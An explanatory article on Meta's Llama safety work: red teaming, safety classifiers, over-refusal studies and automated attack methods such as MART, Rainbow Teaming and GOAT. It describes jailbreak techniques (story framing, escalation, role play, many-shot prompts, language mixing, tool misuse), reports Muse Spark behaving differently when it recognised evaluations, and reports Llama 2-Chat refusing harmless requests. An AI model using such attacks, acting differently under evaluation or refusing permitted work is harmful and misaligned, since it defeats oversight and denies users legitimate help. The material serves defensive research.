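# Meta's red teaming and open safety tools for its Llama models

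## What Meta releases and who is responsible for its safety

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta released between 2023 and 2025. A large language model writes answers, summaries or computer code by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves, while other large firms kept their newest models on their own machines and let people use them through an app or a paid connection. Meta could not monitor or fix downloaded copies, so it had to do most of its own safety work before release. It also published tools that other people could use to test and filter whatever they built on Llama.

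### The file and the service

The download consists mainly of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit a huge body of existing text. For the larger versions of the first Llama, that text came to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia, books, the code site GitHub and other sources, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model with freely available software. Fortune (2026) described open weights as trained parameters that anyone can "download, inspect, and modify". One of Meta's reasons for releasing Llama, according to New America's *Responsible Use*, is that small organisations cannot afford to train such a model from scratch.

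Meta has usually published two versions of a model, a base model and a chat model. A base model has had only its first training on text. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since either could plausibly come next in a text. A chat model is a base model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here chosen to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. With the second Llama, Meta released both a base model and Llama 2-Chat, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The refusals are stored in the model's parameters along with everything else it has learned, so anyone who has the file can strengthen or weaken them with further training.

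A hosted model runs on its operator's computers. Users send it text through an app or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The operator can read the requests, block some of them, replace the model with a corrected version, or close an abuser's account. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly* says that for the AI features in its own apps, the company fine-tunes the model for safety, tests it with adversarial prompts, and then adds classifiers that look for unsafe inputs and outputs. Those classifiers are system-level safeguards, meaning protections that whoever runs the model puts around it. They are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads a Llama model gets the results of the safety training but has to supply any system-level safeguards.

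### The leak of the first Llama

Meta at first intended to restrict who could have the weights. It announced the original model, then spelled LLaMA, on February 24, 2023, and *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a help to researchers without large computers of their own. Meta decided on applications for access case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Within days, a user of the message board 4chan had posted the weights as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' machines, and people who had never applied were running the model at home.

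Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy struck the right balance. It also asked GitHub to take down at least one copy on copyright grounds, and that copy went offline. Such requests can be sent to a website's owner, but they do little about files shared directly between private computers.

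In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senior members of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, complained that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In their letter, they listed spam, fraud, malware and harassment among the likely misuses (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of release, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that nobody could restrain the model's spread. These questions are still worth asking about any release of weights, and the leak had shown that vetting applicants was a weak answer to them.

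In July 2023 Meta dropped the vetting and released Llama 2 to developers in general, with more than 100 partner organisations and a guide to responsible use. Its researchers argued in *Llama 2* (2023) that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. They acknowledged that they had run their tests only in English and could not cover every scenario. They told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before putting Llama 2-Chat into any application.

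### Purple Llama

That advice was hard for a small firm with no safety staff to follow. On December 7, 2023, Meta started Purple Llama, an umbrella project for free safety tools. Meta wrote in *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) that it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers who wanted to use these models responsibly. It argued that people who build AI systems cannot deal with the problems alone. By then people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times.

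The name Purple Llama comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its failures before someone hostile does, and a blue team defends it. Purple teaming combines the two jobs, so that the attackers' findings go straight to the people who build the defences. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* acknowledges this origin and says that generative AI needs both attack and defence. For a language model, red teaming mostly means writing prompts that try to draw out a harmful answer, though it can also mean attacking the software around the model.

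Two new components came out on the first day:

- CyberSecEval, a set of tests that measure, among other things, how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack.
- Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, counted a third, the 27-page *Responsible Use Guide* that Meta had first published with Llama 2. The guide covers red teaming, ways to reduce risks in a model's inputs and outputs, and channels through which users can report bad answers. Willison was disappointed that it mentioned prompt injection only once and defined it wrongly. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of a model that reads it. Meta had described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer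 to a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. The mistake matters because a filter for forbidden topics will not detect a hidden instruction to forward someone's email.

Meta promised permissive licences for the components, allowing both research and commercial use, whereas the first Llama had been for research only. It named twenty partners, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia; Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models; and MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks. Meta said little about what each partner would do beyond helping to improve and distribute the tools. Its plans for measurement were more definite. It was working with the website Papers With Code and with HELM, a set of model evaluations from Stanford University, to add the new security tests to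 their benchmarks.

Meta was still working out how to evaluate the safety of AI models, according to Joseph Spisak, its director of product management for generative AI. "There's no real ground truth", he said in Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023), adding that the company needed a community to help standardise the methods. Meta published the tools partly to recruit that community.

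### From Llama 3 to Muse

With Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, Meta began to describe the model as one part of a larger system. Meta's July 2024 *Responsible Use Guide* for Llama 3.1 "puts the developer in the driver seat", with the model as the foundation and the developer designing the rest of the system for a particular purpose. Meta supplied a new version of Llama Guard and a default safety configuration that developers could change.

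Llama 4 came out in April 2025 with another update to Llama Guard. The Llama 4 page of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* gives new advice on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Critics alleged that Meta had trained the model on the answers to public tests used to compare models. A former Meta executive denied it at the time, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026): "that's simply not true and we would never do that." The dispute was about scores for ability, not safety. *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta then reorganised its AI work, paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer.

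On April 8, 2026, Meta launched the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it was available only on Meta's website and app, with an API preview for selected users. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama but noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised open models later in the series. Meta released an upgrade on July 9, which its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes as built for agents.

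Meta released the promised open model, Muse Glimmer, on August 10. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer, and Meta made it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions, which Willison (2026) thought a clear improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay opposing the control of advanced AI by a few companies or governments (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Associated Press, 2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

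It did so on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two desktop computers. It was no longer Meta's best model. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out at the start of September, and Meta would not say whether it would open those weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On October 12, Meta had launched its most capable models, which are available through its API and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Muse Ember, the smallest Muse model, followed on November 9, also for the API (Meta, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). Meta now releases some models with open weights and others through its API, and you can't tell from a model's size which kind of release it will get.

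### Who controls what

For a hosted Muse model, Meta trains, tests, filters and monitors. For a downloaded Llama the work divides, roughly as follows.

| Task | Downloaded Llama model | Model on Meta's own service |
|---|---|---|
| First training and safety fine-tuning | Meta | Meta |
| Tests before release | Meta | Meta |
| Tests of the finished application | Developer | Meta for its own apps, the developer for others |
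| Filters on prompts and answers | Developer | Meta, and the developer if it adds its own |
| Monitoring of use and of complaints | Developer | Meta, and the developer for its own application |
| Later changes to the weights | Anyone with a copy | Meta |

Many developers rent an open model from a third party, a hosting company, instead of running it themselves. Meta named seven such services for Muse Spark Open on the day of release. A hosting company can filter and monitor much as Meta does on its own service, but the company and its customers decide whether it does.

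Meta's documents make the same distinction. A later edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* has one chapter on aligning the model and another on aligning the system around it. Meta writes in its instructions for developers that "you should deploy appropriate system level safeguards" and points to its free classifiers. Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, the user gets the model "as is", without warranty. The user is also "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate and takes on the risks that come with it.

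This division of responsibility suits a well-intentioned developer, such as a bank that wants a customer chatbot and has every reason to install the filters. It does not stop someone who downloads the weights to write fraudulent emails and leaves the filters out. Meta's only protection against that person is the safeguards it built into the weights before release, and it can judge how well they will work only from its tests. Critics raised this problem in 2023, when Axios reported that they considered the guide insufficient for managing misuse "in the wild".

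Such tests have limits even for a hosted model. Before Meta launched Muse Spark, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that the model recognised test situations more often than any other it had observed. The model called some of them "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta accepted that such a model may behave differently once in use. Its own follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta went ahead with the launch because it judged the model to be within safe margins "given its deployment context", a service that Meta itself ran.

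Because open weights can be deployed in many different contexts, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and it reported that the model met the thresholds for release. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for fine-tuning it. It is unclear how well Meta's pre-release results would apply to a copy that someone retrained a month later and ran without a filter, in a language the testers never tried.

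## Testing by people before release: Llama 2 and Llama 3

Anyone who downloads a Llama model also gets the faults that Meta failed to find. Meta can look for them with a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts with a standard method of scoring the answers. The scores let Meta compare versions, but a benchmark covers only the problems its writers thought of. Cristian Canton, then Meta's head of Responsible AI, warned in the slides for *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI* (2023) that benchmarks "do not tell the whole story". He recommended red teaming because it lets testers explore "the long tails", the great many requests that are each very rare but, taken together, reach a widely used model often.

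### The Llama 2 red team

Meta had more than 350 people attack Llama 2. These testers were employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors, according to Meta's paper *Llama 2*. Some knew cybersecurity, machine learning or software engineering. Others were experts in election fraud, misinformation, law, policy, civil rights or ethics, and a few were creative writers.

Each tester first read definitions of the risk categories and saw only a few example attacks. Meta then assigned each tester to a subteam that worked on one kind of risk or one method of attack. Without these assignments, the testers would probably have concentrated on the same few topics. The risks included criminal planning, human trafficking, controlled drugs, privacy violations, and unqualified advice on health or money. The methods included hypothetical questions, misspelled prompts, and long conversations.

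Creative writers were a sensible choice of tester, because one tester found that asking an early version for a song, story or poem reliably produced material it otherwise refused to write. Another had most success with requests phrased in positive, empowering language. Some versions called a request inappropriate, then wrote "With that said" and fulfilled it. Testers also wrote some prompts in other languages, a well-known way around safety training, but they looked for harmful answers only in English.

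After each conversation, the tester labelled the risks involved and rated the degree of risk on a five-point scale. Meta studied the labels to find weaknesses in the current version and used the conversations as training material.

For the retraining, Meta paid annotators to write safe, helpful answers to dangerous prompts, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. The annotators also compared several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and picked the safest. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers for safety, and then trained the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta switched entirely to this method after collecting only a few thousand written answers, because by then the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

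Meta also used context distillation, which needed no new human-written examples. It put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous prompt and recorded the model's answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. Since this sometimes made a good answer vaguer, Meta kept the new answer only when the reward model scored it higher than the old one.

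Testers then attacked the new version, and the cycle went on for several months. Meta had also trained a version with 34 billion parameters, but delayed its release in July 2023 because of a "lack of time to sufficiently red team".

### Counting successful attacks

To follow progress from one round to the next, Meta used a measure it called γ (gamma). It is the number of prompts that draw a violating answer, divided by the hours that all the testers worked:

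γ = violating prompts found ÷ (testers × hours each)

Meta confusingly called γ the model's "robustness", even though a lower value means a more robust model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. An average tester needed about 33 minutes to find a violation at the start and about two and a quarter hours at the end. At the final rate, a thousand equally skilled people would still have found about 450 violating prompts in an hour.

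The number depends on the testers as well as the model. In a hypothetical example, ten testers work for four hours each, and two are much better at the job than the rest.

| Invented example | Person-hours | Violating prompts | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, all ten testers | 40 | 72 | 1.8 |
| Retrained version, all ten testers | 40 | 18 | 0.45 |
| Retrained version, the two best testers | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |
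| Retrained version, the other eight | 32 | 4 | 0.125 |

Meta would have concluded that the retraining had achieved almost nothing if all its testers had been like the two best. A team like the other eight would have led it to report that the same model was fourteen times more robust than the first version.

γ also depends on how testers work. A tester who spends an hour on one elaborate conversation may find a single serious failure, while one who types small variations on a known trick may find a dozen trivial ones. Testers also get better with practice, which raises γ, or run out of ideas, which lowers it. Meta's definition ties γ to an exercise by a particular set of experts, so comparing two versions makes sense only if similar people attack both equally hard. Comparing Meta's γ with another company's would make little sense.

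Meta also tested each new candidate with the prompts that had succeeded in earlier rounds. On average, 90 percent of them no longer worked. This method avoids the problem of changing testers because the prompts stay the same. But Meta was also using data from these exercises for training, so the model may have learned to resist those prompts or similar ones. The result therefore shows that Meta fixed known failures, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist new attacks worded differently.

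To compare Llama 2-Chat with other companies' models, Meta used a fixed set of roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, about a third of them multi-turn conversations. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Meta counted it as a violation if most of them judged it unsafe. Llama 2-Chat did as well as the other models or better. The researchers warned that their content standards were likely to favour Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to those standards. They also noted that Falcon, a rival open model, had a violation rate of around 4 percent, close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, mostly because it gave very short answers, which were also less helpful.

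*HarmBench* (2024), an outside framework for comparing attacks written by programs, later added support for the work. In its tests, Llama 2-Chat withstood many of the attacks better than any other model. That result can't be attributed to red teaming by hand alone, which was only one part of the model's safety training.

### Outside testers at DEF CON

When Llama 2 came out, Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) reported that Meta planned to submit its Llama models for more testing at DEF CON, a yearly hackers' convention. The event took place in August 2023, a month after the release, so anything found there could help only later versions. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Meta among the eight companies whose models 2,244 people attacked at the event.

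Nobody can work out from the results how Llama did. AI Village, one of the groups that ran the event, says in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that the organisers had agreed with the companies to hide which model was which. The published data covers more than 17,000 conversations but doesn't name the company behind each model. The organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), says the models were also not equivalent, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied whole systems with filters.

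The most successful strategies at the event, such as asking for a story or a role play, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, as Meta's own testers had found with songs and poems. Judging the answers was harder than the organisers had expected. At a trial run at Howard University, one organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions and concluded that final grading needed more than one person.

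Because Llama 2's weights were public, outsiders could also run their own tests on it. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes one such exercise.

### Refusing harmless requests

The best-known complaint about Llama 2-Chat was that it refused too much. Asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request". In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured how often it refused harmless requests. They wrote 250 safe questions that look dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, another puts violence in a harmless setting such as a video game, and others ask for definitions or historical facts. They also included 200 unsafe questions, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. They made most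 of these by changing a word or two in a safe question, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

The researchers read and labelled every answer themselves. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully answered |
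|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Llama 2-Chat did worst on violent words in safe settings. With the original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 such questions and partly refused the other. Röttger and colleagues suspected that it had learned to react to certain words regardless of context. If "killing" had appeared mostly in dangerous prompts during safety training, the model could get good results by refusing whenever it saw the word. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

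Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after an earlier version of the study and other criticism. Removing the prompt cut full refusals on this test by more than half without leading the model to answer any unsafe question in full. The weights did not change, so a model's refusal rate depends on its instructions as well as its weights, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can change the instructions.

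Meta had looked for false refusals before release and found very few, about 0.05 percent on its ordinary helpfulness prompts. This is compatible with the 38 percent on XSTest, which consists entirely of questions designed to confuse a model and doesn't represent what people normally ask. Meta had seen the same weakness on a smaller scale with its own set of 210 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The model refused far more of these than of the ordinary prompts, and more safety data in the training mix made the problem worse. The researchers admitted in *Llama 2* that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far", but they still released the model.

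XSTest describes its own limits. Its questions are short, in English and not part of a longer conversation. The test can expose particular weaknesses, but a good score doesn't prove that a model has none.

### Two error rates for Llama 3

When Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it acknowledged the complaints. Meta (2024) said that it did not want the model to refuse "How do I kill a computer program?" just because it should refuse the same question about a neighbour. It added training examples that showed the difference. In the main announcement the same day, Meta reported that it had "substantially reduced false refusal rates", but it gave no figure in either post.

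*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper on the whole Llama 3 family, gave the details in July. Meta's safety training mainly aimed to lower two rates. The violation rate is the share of test prompts to which the model gives an answer that breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. Either rate is easy to bring to zero alone, by having the model refuse every prompt or answer every prompt.

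Meta measured the violation rate on adversarial prompts written by people, some blunt and some with elaborate jailbreaks. It measured false refusals on borderline prompts, also written by people, which sound suspicious but have a plausible safe answer, for example a request for ways to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta also used both kinds of prompts in training and adjusted the mix while watching both rates.

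The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed a larger proportion of safety examples than the 70-billion one to become about as safe. Larger models were better at telling an adversarial prompt from a borderline one, so they could reach a low violation rate with fewer false refusals. A developer who picks the small model because it is cheap to run may therefore get a worse trade-off between safety and false refusals.

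The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, violated safety policy much less often than a rival open model, but it also refused more harmless prompts. Meta found a similar tradeoff when it compared the model with one commercial system on long documents and web search. Adding Llama Guard, Meta's safeguard classifier, further reduced violations but increased false refusals. All of these results come from Meta's private benchmarks. Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce them, so it did not name the competitors.

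Later researchers have also reported both errors and have tried to measure them more precisely. *FalseReject* (2025) criticises the common method of searching answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses subtle refusals. It instead sorts answers into direct refusal, full compliance, and safe partial compliance, in which the model leaves out the harmful part and still helps. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared four open models in Chinese. Their rates of unsafe answers ranged from about 11 percent for Qwen3.5 to 28 percent for Kimi-K2.5, and their refusal rates did not explain the ranking.

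Meta announced a lower overall refusal rate for Llama 4 than for the previous generation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that this is Meta's own figure and may change with the system prompt, the filters and any further fine-tuning. A lower refusal rate is an improvement only if violations have not risen, so it needs to be reported with the violation rate.

### What 4,000 clean answers would prove

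Meta's Llama 3 benchmark had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability. Even if a model got through 4,000 adversarial prompts without a violation, its true violation rate might still be above zero, because the test could have missed failures by chance.

If the true rate is p, and each prompt is an independent random draw, the chance of 4,000 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

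(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4000) ≈ 0.00075, or 0.075 percent

If the model violated on more than about one in 1,300 such prompts, a run with no violations would happen less than one time in twenty. A tester could therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below that level. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts quickly gives almost the same answer.

Meta did not report that its testing found no violations, and its total of 4,000 prompts included borderline ones. If half the prompts were adversarial, finding no violations among them would give an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the violation rate. The bound also depends on the judges, since any violation they miss is counted as a safe answer.

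A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only prompts like those in the test. It would suit a customer-service chatbot whose users ask much the same things every day, if the test prompts were a random sample of their questions. Someone who wants a harmful answer drops whatever fails, changes the wording and tries again, so their prompts aren't a random sample. Even an unskilled attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.075 percent chance of working, would have about a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

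A skilled attacker can succeed far more often than this bound suggests. A model might answer safely except when a request comes in one unusual format, in which case it always complies. If none of the 4,000 test prompts uses that format, the model passes every test and the bound is still 0.075 percent. An attacker who discovers the format succeeds every time and can post it online, and Meta can't block it in copies that people have already downloaded.

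### Attacking Llama 3

Meta therefore still needed people to look for prompts that were missing from the benchmark. Its Llama 3 red team had experts in cybersecurity, responsible AI, adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on learning systems) and integrity (the industry's word for work against abuse on its platforms). Specialists in the language and culture of particular countries joined them. Pavlova, Evtimov and two colleagues from the team described the work the following month in a DEF CON talk, *Taming the Beast* (2024). One of those colleagues, a leader of the AI red team, had led Meta's conventional security red team for more than six years.

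The testers began with one ability at a time and then combined them. In English, multi-turn conversations mostly produced more harmful answers than single prompts did. Some testers started with a fairly innocent request and asked for a slightly more extreme version at each turn. Once the model had given one violating answer, it often had trouble going back to refusing. Other testers gave the model a character to play, called the request hypothetical, or forbade it to use the phrases in which it normally refused. Asking for a disclaimer or a trigger warning also helped attacks succeed. The red team guessed that a warning gave the model a way to comply that still resembled its safety training.

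These attacks worked on many successive versions of the model, especially in combination. Meta added what it discovered to its benchmarks and training data, so a later benchmark contained attacks missing from an earlier one.

#### Languages

Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, according to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), so Meta had to test its answers in languages other than English too. Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so it had to collect new examples for each one. Native speakers wrote prompts for the tests, and Meta sometimes added prompts translated from English.

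The red team got more violations by mixing languages in one conversation than by using a single language. Languages with little training data were also easier to attack, though the answers were often too poor to be of much use. Slang caused errors in both directions. Sometimes an answer looked harmful at first, but the model had misunderstood the slang and produced nothing harmful.

#### Long inputs and tools

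Llama 3.1 could take in far longer texts than Llama 2, which made many-shot jailbreaking possible. The attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with dangerous requests, then adds a real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on examples in which the response stayed safe despite such a history, and reported that this neutralised attacks with as many as 256 invented exchanges, with little or no increase in false refusals. In a separate test, Meta gave the model a long document that could be misused and asked questions about it.

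Tools such as web search gave attackers other ways to misuse the model. A tester could ask for several tools at once, one of them for a harmful purpose, and early versions would sometimes run them all. Scrambled or coded text could trigger a search that the model would have refused in plain words, and testers could then use other tricks to get the results. Meta concentrated its measurements on search and conceded that tool use is hard to secure fully because there are so many possible tools. Meta's testers never tried the tools a developer uses when connecting Llama to a company's email or payment system.

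#### Child safety and privacy

Meta brought in a separate team of experts to test child safety. They tried several ways of reaching set objectives instead of working through a list of prompts, and Meta used their findings to fine-tune the model and widen its benchmarks. Specialists in particular countries checked for content whose meaning depends on local context. Meta also had testers try, partly by hand and partly with the help of AI, to make the model reveal information about private individuals that it had memorised in training.

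Meta's account of the Llama 3 red team describes the attacks that worked in more detail than its account of Llama 2's, enough for a developer to try them, but it gives fewer numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not state how many people took part, how long they worked or how often they succeeded, and it has no measure comparable to Llama 2's γ. A developer can learn what to test for from the paper, but not how much harder Llama 3 was to break than Llama 2.

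## Testing by programs that write attacks

More than 350 people attacked Llama 2 over several months, but they tried only a small part of what users might type. Ten kinds of risk and ten ways of asking make 100 combinations, before anyone varies the wording, the language or the length of the conversation. Testers also have to start again each time the model is retrained, because its weaknesses may have changed. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote that a typical exercise keeps dozens or hundreds of people writing prompts and answers, which is "extremely costly and slow".

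Meta's researchers had language models write the attacks. One model, the attacker, writes prompts for the model under test, the target. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether the target's answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, measured with a stated judge and number of attempts. Meta's researchers published three such methods in 2023 and 2024, which differ mainly in how they use the results of earlier attacks to create the next one.

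### MART: training both sides in turn

MART stands for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming. Ge and colleagues began with about 2,400 adversarial prompts written by hand and sorted by risk and style, and kept roughly 700 of them for evaluation. The attacker and the target both started as the 65-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, fine-tuned to follow instructions but with little safety training. The attacker practised on the handwritten prompts until it could take one and write another of the same risk and style. Each round then had five steps:

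1. The attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models made for Llama 2 score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
5. The target trains on those of its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The helpfulness score kept curt refusals out of the training data, so that the target would not simply learn to refuse everything.

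The violation rate on the evaluation prompts fell from 31.4 percent before MART to 4.8 percent after four rounds. But about 30 percent of the attacker's new prompts worked in the first round and 32 percent in the second, even though the violation rate on the evaluation prompts fell from 15 to 10 percent between those rounds. The fixed prompts alone would not have shown that the attacker was still as effective. Its success rate was down to 10 percent by the fourth round, and the researchers stopped because too few successful attacks were left to train on. They suspected that further progress would require other attack methods or human testers.

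These rates all come from the safety reward model, which had also helped to choose the target's training answers, so the target might have learned to score well without becoming much safer. When Ge and colleagues had people check, the annotators put the violation rate at 17.2 percent before MART and 8 percent after it, a fall of about 54 percent, compared with 85 percent under the reward model. Training against the reward model may not explain the whole gap, since the reward model also flagged only about half as many violations as the annotators did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had no part in MART. The annotators found a lower violation rate, 4.2 percent, in answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which was developed with much more testing by people.

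Ge and colleagues suggested extending the contest to whole conversations. *MTSA* (2025), a study from outside Meta, did so and used MART as one of its baselines.

### Rainbow Teaming: filling a grid

An attacker rewarded only for success may find one trick and repeat it. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, dealt with this by keeping a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for one combination, such as fraud and misspelling. The researchers adapted the idea from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method, and ran these steps 2,000 times:

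1. The program picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose attacks are still weak.
2. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk, and then its style.
3. The program throws the result away if the wording is too close to the original.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. A Llama 2 judge compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer gets the cell.

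Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when the researchers confined each prompt to its own cell.

The researchers then had GPT-4, which took no part in the search, judge the finished grids. It judged about 92 percent of the prompts successful against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 98 percent against two other open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The 92 percent figure covers only the winning prompts, after an average of about 20 tries per cell, not everything the program wrote. Without the wording check in step 3, the success rate rose to 99 percent, but the prompts were much more alike, so the researchers learned less about the target from them.

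Many of the prompts also worked on models not used in the search. Those found with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 succeeded 66 percent of the time against the hosted model GPT-4o, when the researchers allowed four answers to each prompt and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. An attacker can therefore develop prompts on a downloaded Llama, where no operator is watching, and then use them against a hosted model.

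Samvelyan and colleagues also tried to make Llama 2-Chat more resistant to these attacks. They filled 15 grids, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on safe answers to the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The attacks' success rate on those 300 prompts fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. When they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the success rate reached 39 percent. It was higher because the 300 prompts had been developed against the original model, while the new search could adapt to the weaknesses that remained. The 39 percent is the more useful figure for a model with open weights, because anyone with a copy can run a new search.

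*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta later used Rainbow Teaming to generate some of the adversarial prompts for Llama 3's safety training.

### GOAT: holding a conversation

MART and Rainbow Teaming attack with single prompts, but the people who tested Llama 3 usually got more harmful answers from conversations. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, set out to automate that part of their work. GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, uses an attacker that Meta had trained to be helpful whether or not a request was safe. The attacker had no special training in red teaming. Its instructions contain a harmful goal and descriptions of seven known techniques, among them fictional scenarios, personas and hiding a request among harmless ones. At each turn it writes four things:

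1. an observation about the target's last answer
2. a thought about how close the conversation is to the goal
3. a strategy, which may combine several techniques
4. the next message to the target

The target receives only the attacker's message. Its answer goes back to the attacker, and the exchange continues for up to five turns. A judge then checks the answers and counts the conversation as a successful attack if any of them is unsafe. In successful attacks on Llama 3.1, the attacker usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a more even mix of techniques by the last turn. Testers can add a technique by describing it in ordinary language, without retraining.

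Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on five models, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and Llama 3 70B as the judge. They ran ten conversations per request. At least one of the ten succeeded for 97 percent of the requests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 88 percent with GPT-4-Turbo and 85 percent with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Llama 2-Chat was the oldest model and the hardest to break, and the Llama 2 family has the worst reputation for refusing harmless questions.

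GOAT did better on every model than Crescendo, an earlier method that starts with an innocent question and escalates gradually. Both used the same attacker and were limited to five turns. The researchers chose that limit because Llama 2 can process only a small amount of text at once. It probably favoured GOAT, since Crescendo needed more turns to reach its best results.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

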